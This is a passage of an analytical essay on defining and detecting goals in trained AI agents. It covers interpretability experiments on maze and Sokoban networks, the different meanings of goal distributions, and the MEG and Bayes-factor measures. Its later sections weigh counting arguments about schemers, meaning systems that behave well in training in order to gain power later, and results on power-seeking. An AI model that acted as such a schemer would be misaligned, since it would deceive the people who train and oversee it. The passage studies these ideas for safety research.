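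Arghal and colleagues tried this by copying activations from a grid in which the model or the goal was somewhere else. Copying them at a single layer never changed the model's move in 456 attempts, but copying them at all layers at once did. The second result reveals little about which representation matters, because replacing every layer's activations for the text of the grid is almost the same as showing the model the other grid. The map that the probe recovered may be a by-product of the one the model uses.

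Interventions worked better on a smaller network. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied a network trained on mazes where the cheese was always near the top right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. Three distances, including the one from the cheese to the corner, predicted where it would go with 82% accuracy, compared with 71% for always guessing "cheese".

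In a layer about halfway through the network, 11 of the 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of activations, tracked the position of the cheese. The researchers replaced these channels' activations with ones from another maze. If the cheese was in a different place in that maze, the network's preferred move at a key junction changed in 40% of cases, compared with 11% if the cheese was in the same place. Setting one of the layer's 32,768 activations to a high value often sent the network towards the corresponding part of the maze. Moving the real cheese had a stronger effect, so other parts of the network must track it too.

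Unlike the small networks in which Rajcic and Søgaard failed to find goals, this network steers towards an outcome over many steps, and its behaviour depends on channels that Mini and colleagues located and call goal representations. But the channels record where the cheese is, and a network that avoided cheese would need the same information. Cheese is a goal because of how the rest of the network responds to its position, and the experiment does not isolate that part. The network's two destinations also fit poorly with Xu's picture of one compact goal.

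An intervention may change a network's output as intended without acting on the representation that the network normally uses. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) compares two ways of changing a model's answer on a task that requires updating a state step by step. Editing the part of the activations that normally holds the state produced the intended next state 80% of the time. Adding a steering vector, a fixed change to the activations, produced it 64% of the time on new examples, but less than 14% of that change lay in the part that holds the state. This is why Mini and colleagues' swaps are more convincing than their edit of a single activation. The swapped values came from the network's own runs, while they tuned the edited value by hand.

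The best evidence for an inner process comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and a bad push can make the level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung et al., 2025) studied a network with no built-in world model or search procedure. For each square, linear probes with only 160 parameters could decode the direction from which the agent would next enter it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Together, these directions form a plan for the level.

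Bush and colleagues watched the plans grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets as the network computed. Sometimes a longer route replaced an obvious one that would not have worked. Changing the representation of the plan changed what the agent did. During training, the plans appeared at about the same time as the agent began to benefit from extra computation before moving.

This matches conjecture 1a, which predicts that an agent that tends to achieve its goal has an explicit optimization process. It is only one case, and the researchers chose a type of agent that others already suspected of planning, so it does not show how common such processes are. It also provides less support for conjecture 1b, which requires an explicit representation of the goal. Every level has the same goal, so the network could build the preference for boxes on targets into its search without representing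 it separately.

A more direct test of conjecture 1b would use a network trained to seek cheese in some episodes and avoid it in others, depending on a signal at the start. Researchers could keep the maze and the cheese's position fixed, look for activations that differ between the two kinds of episode, and swap them. If the swap turned seeking into avoidance while the network still tracked the cheese correctly, they would have found a representation of what the network is pursuing, in addition to one of where the cheese is.

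## Which distributions over goals are priors

Adam Shimi asked Mark Xu whether his "distribution over goals" was the prior in Bayesian goal inference. The definitions described so far weight or list goals in at least five ways, and only one of these is a prior in that sense.

- An observer's prior gives the probability of each candidate goal before the observer has seen the behaviour.
- An observer's posterior gives the same probabilities afterwards.
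- A set of allowed goals specifies which goals count, without weighting them.
- A frequency is the share of agents in some population that have a given goal. The population may be imaginary, such as all the agents that a training process could produce.
- An agent's own weights are how much it cares about each of several things.

Suppose 70% of the walkers in a corridor want to reach A and the rest want to reach B. An observer who knows nothing else about a particular walker should start with a prior of 0.7 for A. If the walker steps left, the observer's probability for A rises to 0.95, but the proportion of walkers who want to reach A is still 70%.

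Neither number describes a walker that wants both places and values A at 0.7 and B at 0.3. If the places are equally far away and the walker can visit only one, it will always head for A, whereas 30% of the walkers in the mixed population head for B. If an observer were certain that the walker has these weights, the observer's posterior would have zero entropy, although the weights themselves have an entropy of 0.88 bits.

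The weights in an agent's utility function are easy to mistake for a prior over goals, because both are called weights and written with a w. MacDermott and colleagues adapted MEG from an inverse reinforcement learning method that represents a utility function as a weighted sum of features, with weights w_i. Orseau and colleagues write w_u for the prior weight of a goal. The w_u are an observer's probabilities and sum to 1, while the w_i all belong to one utility function, in which a feature the agent dislikes has a negative weight.

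Active inference, a theory in which agents act to bring about the observations they expect, calls an agent's desires "prior preferences". In *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (2025), the best-performing agents preferred a particular path to the final state and put most of their probability for the first move on the first step of that path. Agents without a preferred path split theirs almost evenly between two correct moves. An agent's prior preferences affect what it does, whereas an observer's prior over the agent's goals cannot.

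| Definition | What it weights or lists | Meaning | Prior in goal inference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baker and colleagues | Places, changes of goal and subgoals | Observer's prior and posterior | Yes |
| Ramachandran and Amir | Reward functions | Observer's prior and posterior | Yes |
| Orseau and colleagues | Utility functions, with weights w_u | Observer's prior and posterior | Yes, given that the system is an agent |
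| Kosoy's rule for utility functions | Utility functions, weighted by simplicity and success | Observer's prior and approximate posterior | The simplicity weight acts as one |
| Kosoy's g | Utility functions, with a penalty for complexity | Allowed set with a penalty | No |
| MEG | A class of utility functions | Allowed set | No |
| Shimi's formulas | Goals simpler than the system, with several scores each | Allowed set | No |
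| Biehl and Virgo; McGregor and colleagues | Interpretations under which the system is optimal | Allowed set | No |
| Kenton and colleagues | Utility variables found by experiment | No distribution | No |
| Everitt and colleagues | One goal stated in the instructions | No distribution | No |
| Xu and Rivera | Random reward functions | Frequency | Only for policies drawn in the same way |
| Turner and colleagues | Rearrangements of a reward function | Frequency | Only if all are equally likely |
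| Active inference | States the agent prefers | Agent's own weights | No |
| Mark Xu's trees | "Possible goals" | Unclear | Probably |

Kosoy's two entries are closely related because her rule gives the highest probability to the goal with the highest g − K(U). A complexity penalty can replace a prior when we want only the best goal, but we need the probabilities to measure how much better that goal is than the others.

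### Low entropy and the walker

If the low-entropy distribution in Mark Xu's behavioural tree is the observer's posterior, low entropy is neither necessary nor sufficient for goals to explain the behaviour well. The following calculations, which are not from his post, use two goals with equal priors, four steps, and the walker that takes the right step with probability 0.9.

| Candidate goals | Steps seen | Average probability under the goals | Probability under a coin | Evidence for agency | Posterior entropy |
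|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Reach A" and "reach A within an hour" | Four left | 0.6561 | 0.0625 | 10.5 | 1 bit |
| "Reach A" and "reach B" | Three left, one right | 0.0369 | 0.0625 | 0.59 | 0.1 bits |

In the top row, every step the walker takes is right for both goals. The steps have a probability of 0.9⁴ = 0.6561 under each goal, so the posterior stays even, with an entropy of 1 bit. Yet the steps are 10.5 times as likely under either goal as under coin tossing.

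In the bottom row, the goals disagree at every step. The steps have probability 0.9³ × 0.1 = 0.0729 if the goal is A and 0.1³ × 0.9 = 0.0009 if it is B. The posterior for A is 0.988, but the average of the two probabilities is 0.0369, which is lower than the coin's 0.0625.

Longer observation makes this problem worse. The odds of A against B are 9 to the power of the number of steps left minus the number of steps right. If a coin decides 100 steps, the two numbers are equal only about 8% of the time. Otherwise they differ by at least two, which gives one of the goals a posterior of at least 0.988. The posterior therefore usually has low entropy even though the steps are random. The evidence for agency does not have this problem. With 52 steps left and 48 right, the steps are nearly 4 × 10²⁰ times as likely under the coin as under the goal-directed model.

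Posterior entropy also depends on how finely the observer divides the goals. Suppose the candidates are A and B, with equal priors. After the walker goes left four times, the posterior entropy is close to zero. If the observer instead splits A's prior equally between "reach A" and "reach A within an hour", the entropy after the same steps is about 1 bit, while the evidence for agency is 5.2 either way. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that behavioural and mechanistic methods both assume that goals can be enumerated. The entropy of a distribution over goals is especially sensitive to how they are enumerated.

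A low-entropy prior, on the other hand, describes only the observer. An observer who gives goal A a prior of 0.99 and one who gives goal B a prior of 0.99 both have priors with an entropy of 0.08 bits. If they watch the same walker take four steps left, which fits A but not B, the evidence for agency is 10.4 for the first observer and 0.11 for the second.

### An answer to Shimi's question

Mark Xu's post uses low entropy where the review restricts the set of goals, which suggests that he had such a restriction in mind. If an observer gives equal weight to n goals, the entropy is log₂ n bits, so restricting the set lowers the entropy. The entropy is 2 bits for the four balloons in Orseau and colleagues' maze and 4 bits for the sixteen made-to-measure goals in the corridor.

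On this reading, the distribution in the behavioural tree is an observer's prior over a small set of candidates, and the answer to Shimi's question is yes. The low entropy then restricts which explanations the observer may use, and it cannot be a property that systems have to different degrees.

Conjecture 1b makes more sense if the distribution is the frequency of each goal among the agents that a training process produces. Whether such agents represent their goals explicitly is an empirical question, and the observer's prior does not affect the answer.

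The behavioural tree requires a goal that had substantial prior weight and predicts the behaviour well. This combination directly increases the evidence for agency, and low entropy is a poor substitute for it.

### How MEG relates to the Bayes factor

MEG uses a set of allowed goals without weighting them, but MacDermott and colleagues say it can be interpreted as the amount of evidence for a goal-directed policy over a purely random one. The following short derivation, which is new here, makes the connection to the Bayes factor precise.

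Suppose we have a finite list of pairs, each consisting of a utility function and a rationality level β, with prior weights that sum to 1. Each pair predicts a policy, and w is the weight of the pair that best predicts the system on average. The Bayes factor B for one episode is the weighted average of the probabilities that the pairs assign to the system's actions, divided by the probability of those actions under uniform guessing.

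A sum of positive terms is at least as large as any one of them. B is therefore at least w times the ratio for the best pair alone. Orseau and colleagues use the same step for their mixture of devices. Taking logarithms and averaging over what the system does gives:

E[ln B] ≥ MEG − ln(1/w)

MEG here is the highest score among the listed pairs. If the list leaves out the best β, MEG will be slightly lower than under the original definition.

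If the system follows the same policy in N independent episodes, the expected log Bayes factor is at least N × MEG − ln(1/w). The log Bayes factor is also at most the log ratio of the best-fitting pair, because the mixture cannot give the observed actions a higher probability than that pair does. As N grows, each pair's average log ratio per episode converges to its expected value, and the highest of these values is MEG. Divided by N, both bounds approach MEG, so the average log Bayes factor per episode does too.

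For example, the mouse that goes to the cheese 80% of the time has a MEG of 0.193. Suppose the observer gives equal weight to ten pairs of a goal and a β. One pair is wanting cheese with β = ln 2, and no other pair predicts the mouse better. Each pair then has weight w = 1/10, so ln(1/w) = ln 10 = 2.30.

| Episodes | Episodes × MEG | Lower bound on the expected log Bayes factor | Bound per episode |
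|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.19 | −2.11 | −2.11 |
| 12 | 2.31 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| 100 | 19.27 | 16.97 | 0.17 |
| 1,000 | 192.74 | 190.44 | 0.19 |

MEG is thus the rate at which evidence for a goal accumulates. The prior affects how long the evidence takes to show, but it does not change the rate as long as it gives the best pair some weight. The choice of which goals to include still matters however long the observer watches, because an excluded goal can never contribute.

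The prior's share of the bound also explains the result for the sixteen made-to-measure goals. The best of them predicts all four steps with certainty, so its MEG is 4 ln 2 = 2.77. Its prior weight is 1/16, and ln 16 is also 2.77. The difference is zero, which matches the Bayes factor of 1 calculated earlier. If the walker repeats the same four steps in a second episode, the Bayes factor rises to 16, because a coin would be unlikely to repeat them.

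When the class of goals is large, an observer may need many episodes of evidence before believing in a goal. Under a simplicity prior, a goal that takes 1,000 bits to describe has a weight of about 2^−1,000. Even if that goal perfectly predicted a two-way choice in each episode, it would take 1,000 episodes to make up for its low weight. MEG doesn't account for this weight, so it can be high for a goal that no reasonable observer would yet believe in.

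The correspondence has two limits. First, the alternative hypothesis is uniform guessing, so a fixed habit can count as evidence for a goal even though Orseau and colleagues' devices might predict the habit better. Second, MEG's class includes β = 0, which is equivalent to uniform guessing. If the observer's list gives pairs with β = 0 a total weight of 0.1, the Bayes factor for agency can never fall below 0.1, even for a coin-tosser. Strong evidence against agency requires a prior that excludes these pairs, as the walker example did by fixing the error rate at 0.1.

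### Random reward functions

Frequencies are the easiest of the other meanings of a distribution over goals to confuse with a prior, because the same numbers can represent either. The weights in Xu and Rivera's ratio describe how someone generated a collection of policies, while those in Orseau and colleagues' otherwise similar ratio represent an observer's beliefs about one system.

Turner and colleagues start with a distribution over reward functions that represents "our prior beliefs about the agent's reward function", though they later move away from this prior. They ask how likely each action is to be optimal, which depends on those beliefs. At the fork where the left path leads to X and the right path leads to Y or Z, an observer who is sure that only X has a reward will expect the walker to go left.

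To get a result that holds for any prior, Turner and colleagues consider all the ways of rearranging which states get which rewards. Suppose the rewards at X, Y and Z are 3, 2 and 1 in some order. X has the highest reward in two of the six possible orders, so left is optimal in two and right is optimal in four. They say that an action tends to be optimal if, whatever rewards we start with, it is optimal in at least as many rearrangements as the alternative. They apply the same test to distributions over rewards by rearranging the distributions in the same way.

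Counting the rearrangements of a reward function does not require any uncertainty about the agent. Turner and colleagues note that their results also apply when we know exactly which reward function the agent will optimise. An observer who knows that the reward is at X should expect the walker to go left, even though four rearrangements make right optimal and only two make left optimal.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), by Turner and Tadepalli, strengthens one of these counts. In a small example with a terminal state, the earlier paper proved that avoiding that state is optimal for at least half of the rearrangements of any reward function. The 2022 paper raises this bound to at least three quarters. It adds that perhaps only one in a million reward functions would make it optimal for Pac-Man to die immediately. In general, the more alternatives there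 are to a terminal state, the larger the majority of rearrangements for which avoiding it is optimal.

Such a majority is a probability only if every rearrangement is equally likely. Turner and colleagues say in a footnote that some may be more likely than others in practice. In their discussion, they say that AI designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but that it may still be hard to find one that does not encourage harmful power-seeking. That is a reason to worry about designers' mistakes, but the size of the majority does not measure how often designers make them.

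### Counting the goals that training might produce

Counting arguments apply similar reasoning to the goals that AI systems acquire in training. Joe Carlsmith's version concerns schemers, systems that behave well in training to gain power later. A system that is not a schemer needs fairly specific goals to score well in training. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because it will behave well whatever that goal is. In this sense, more possible schemers than non-schemers would score well, so we should expect training to produce a schemer, other things being equal.

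*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, an essay by Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope (2024), replies with a parallel argument about overfitting, which means fitting the training examples without learning a rule that works on new ones. A network has to compute a fairly specific function to get new examples right, but it can do almost anything on them if it overfits. There are more ways to overfit, so by this reasoning we should expect training to produce networks that overfit.

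Belrose and Pope illustrate this with a network trained to add four-digit numbers, using 992 of the 100 million possible problems. Among functions that answer those 992 correctly, the share that also answers at least half of the others correctly is too small for standard software to calculate. Yet the network learned to add numbers that were not in its training data.

Belrose and Pope cite an experiment showing that networks can represent the bad functions. Researchers deliberately trained a network to do badly on new examples, and found solutions with nearly perfect accuracy on the training data but less than 53% on the test data, where guessing would give 50%. Ordinary training passed close to many such solutions but ended at a solution with 98.5% accuracy on the test data.

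They blame the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every possibility when there is no reason to favour any. Its results depend on how we divide the possibilities. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026), a forum post, makes the same criticism with Bertrand's paradox, which concerns the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in it. The probability is 1/3 if we choose the chord's endpoints at random, 1/2 if we choose its midpoint at random along a radius, and 1/4 if we choose its midpoint at random anywhere in the circle. The post argues that "a random goal", like "a random chord", has no definite meaning until someone specifies how to choose it.

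Belrose and Pope also object to counting goals in particular. They argue that if talk of goals is a way of summarising behaviour, as Dennett thinks, then training acts on behaviour and the goals follow from that behaviour, so it would be a mistake to spread probability evenly over goals and derive the behaviour from them. This objection is weaker if a network contains a separate representation of its goal, which the experiments on trained agents have not settled.

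### Counting programs instead of functions

A reply in the comments on Belrose and Pope's essay defends counting, but counts the settings of a network's parameters. Many different settings can compute the same function, and simple functions have more such settings. The reply therefore treats counting and simplicity as two ways of describing the same thing.

For example, suppose a toy computer runs programs that are 100-bit strings and ignores whatever follows the end of a rule. A 10-bit rule leaves 90 bits free, so 2^90 strings implement it, compared with 2^70 for a 30-bit rule. If we draw a string at random, the shorter rule is about a million times as likely. A uniform distribution over strings is therefore a simplicity prior over rules, with weight 2^−ℓ for a rule of ℓ bits. Addition is much shorter than a list of arbitrary answers to 100 million problems, so we would predict from this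 count that the network will learn to add.

The commenter thinks the corrected argument still favours schemers, because a program that has to pursue helpfulness must specify helpfulness, while a schemer's program can take its goal from whatever bits happen to be there. The argument assumes that the system can scheme and understands that it is being trained. The commenter accepts that counting provides negligible evidence without this assumption.

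Another commenter asked what counting goals contributes once they have unequal weights. If a biased coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000, nearly all possible guesses about its bias are wrong, but we can still be confident that the bias is close to 0.6. Defenders answered that, under any reasonable account of what networks tend to learn, most of the weight still lies on goals people would not want.

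The reply succeeds against the comparison with overfitting, since a count of programs does not predict that networks overfit. But it makes the conclusion depend on how strongly training favours each goal, which neither side measures. Belrose and Pope conclude that the probability of spontaneous scheming is perhaps 0.1% or less, but refuting an argument for a high probability does not establish a low one, so their conclusion also needs evidence about what training favours. The evidence they offer, such as a tendency of networks to learn functions that change little when the input changes, is indirect.

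In the discussion of the 2026 post, a reader argued that friendly goals would be rare in almost any space of goals one might choose. The post's writer called this a counting argument about counting arguments and compared it to counting DNA sequences. Of all the sequences that would produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse, perhaps only a tiny share would produce one with legs. Yet evolution has produced many such animals, because it does not draw sequences at random. The writer still accepted that counting provides some evidence, but said it should carry less weight the further the count is from how people train AI systems.

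### When a frequency can serve as a prior

A frequency in a population is a suitable prior for an agent from that population if the observer knows nothing else that sets the agent apart. Xu and Rivera construct such a case. They toss a coin, then generate a policy by optimising random rewards if it lands heads or choosing random actions if it lands tails. Someone who receives the policy without seeing the coin should give each method a prior of 0.5. If the coin landed heads, the distribution of random rewards is also the right prior over the policy's reward function. That distribution would be the wrong prior for the taxi policies they trained on the game's standard rewards, because nobody drew those rewards at random.

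Training can supply real frequencies too. Suppose a developer trains 100 networks that differ only in their random starting weights, and 80 turn out to seek cheese while 20 seek a corner of the maze. If the developer started with no view about the proportion, a reasonable prior probability that the next network seeks cheese is 81/102, or 0.79. Ordinary goal inference can then start from this prior. If the network behaves like the walker and its first step is towards the corner and away from the cheese, the probability that it seeks cheese falls to 0.30.

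The developer had to infer the goals of the first 100 networks before counting those goals, which already required a choice model and a prior. If the cheese was always yellow, the developer could not learn from the same mazes how many networks were seeking cheese and how many were seeking yellow things, no matter how many networks were included.

The frequencies also depend on how the agents were trained. A comment on Belrose and Pope's essay cites an experiment by Langosco and colleagues that used a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to go right instead of seeking the coin. Moving the coin in a couple of per cent of the training episodes fixed this. A prior based on agents trained on the original game would have been badly wrong about agents trained on the modified one.

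Nobody has a sample of the advanced systems that the counting arguments are about. People can still hold priors over those systems' goals, but if they base those priors on evidence from current training, they need to argue that the future systems will resemble the ones researchers have tested.
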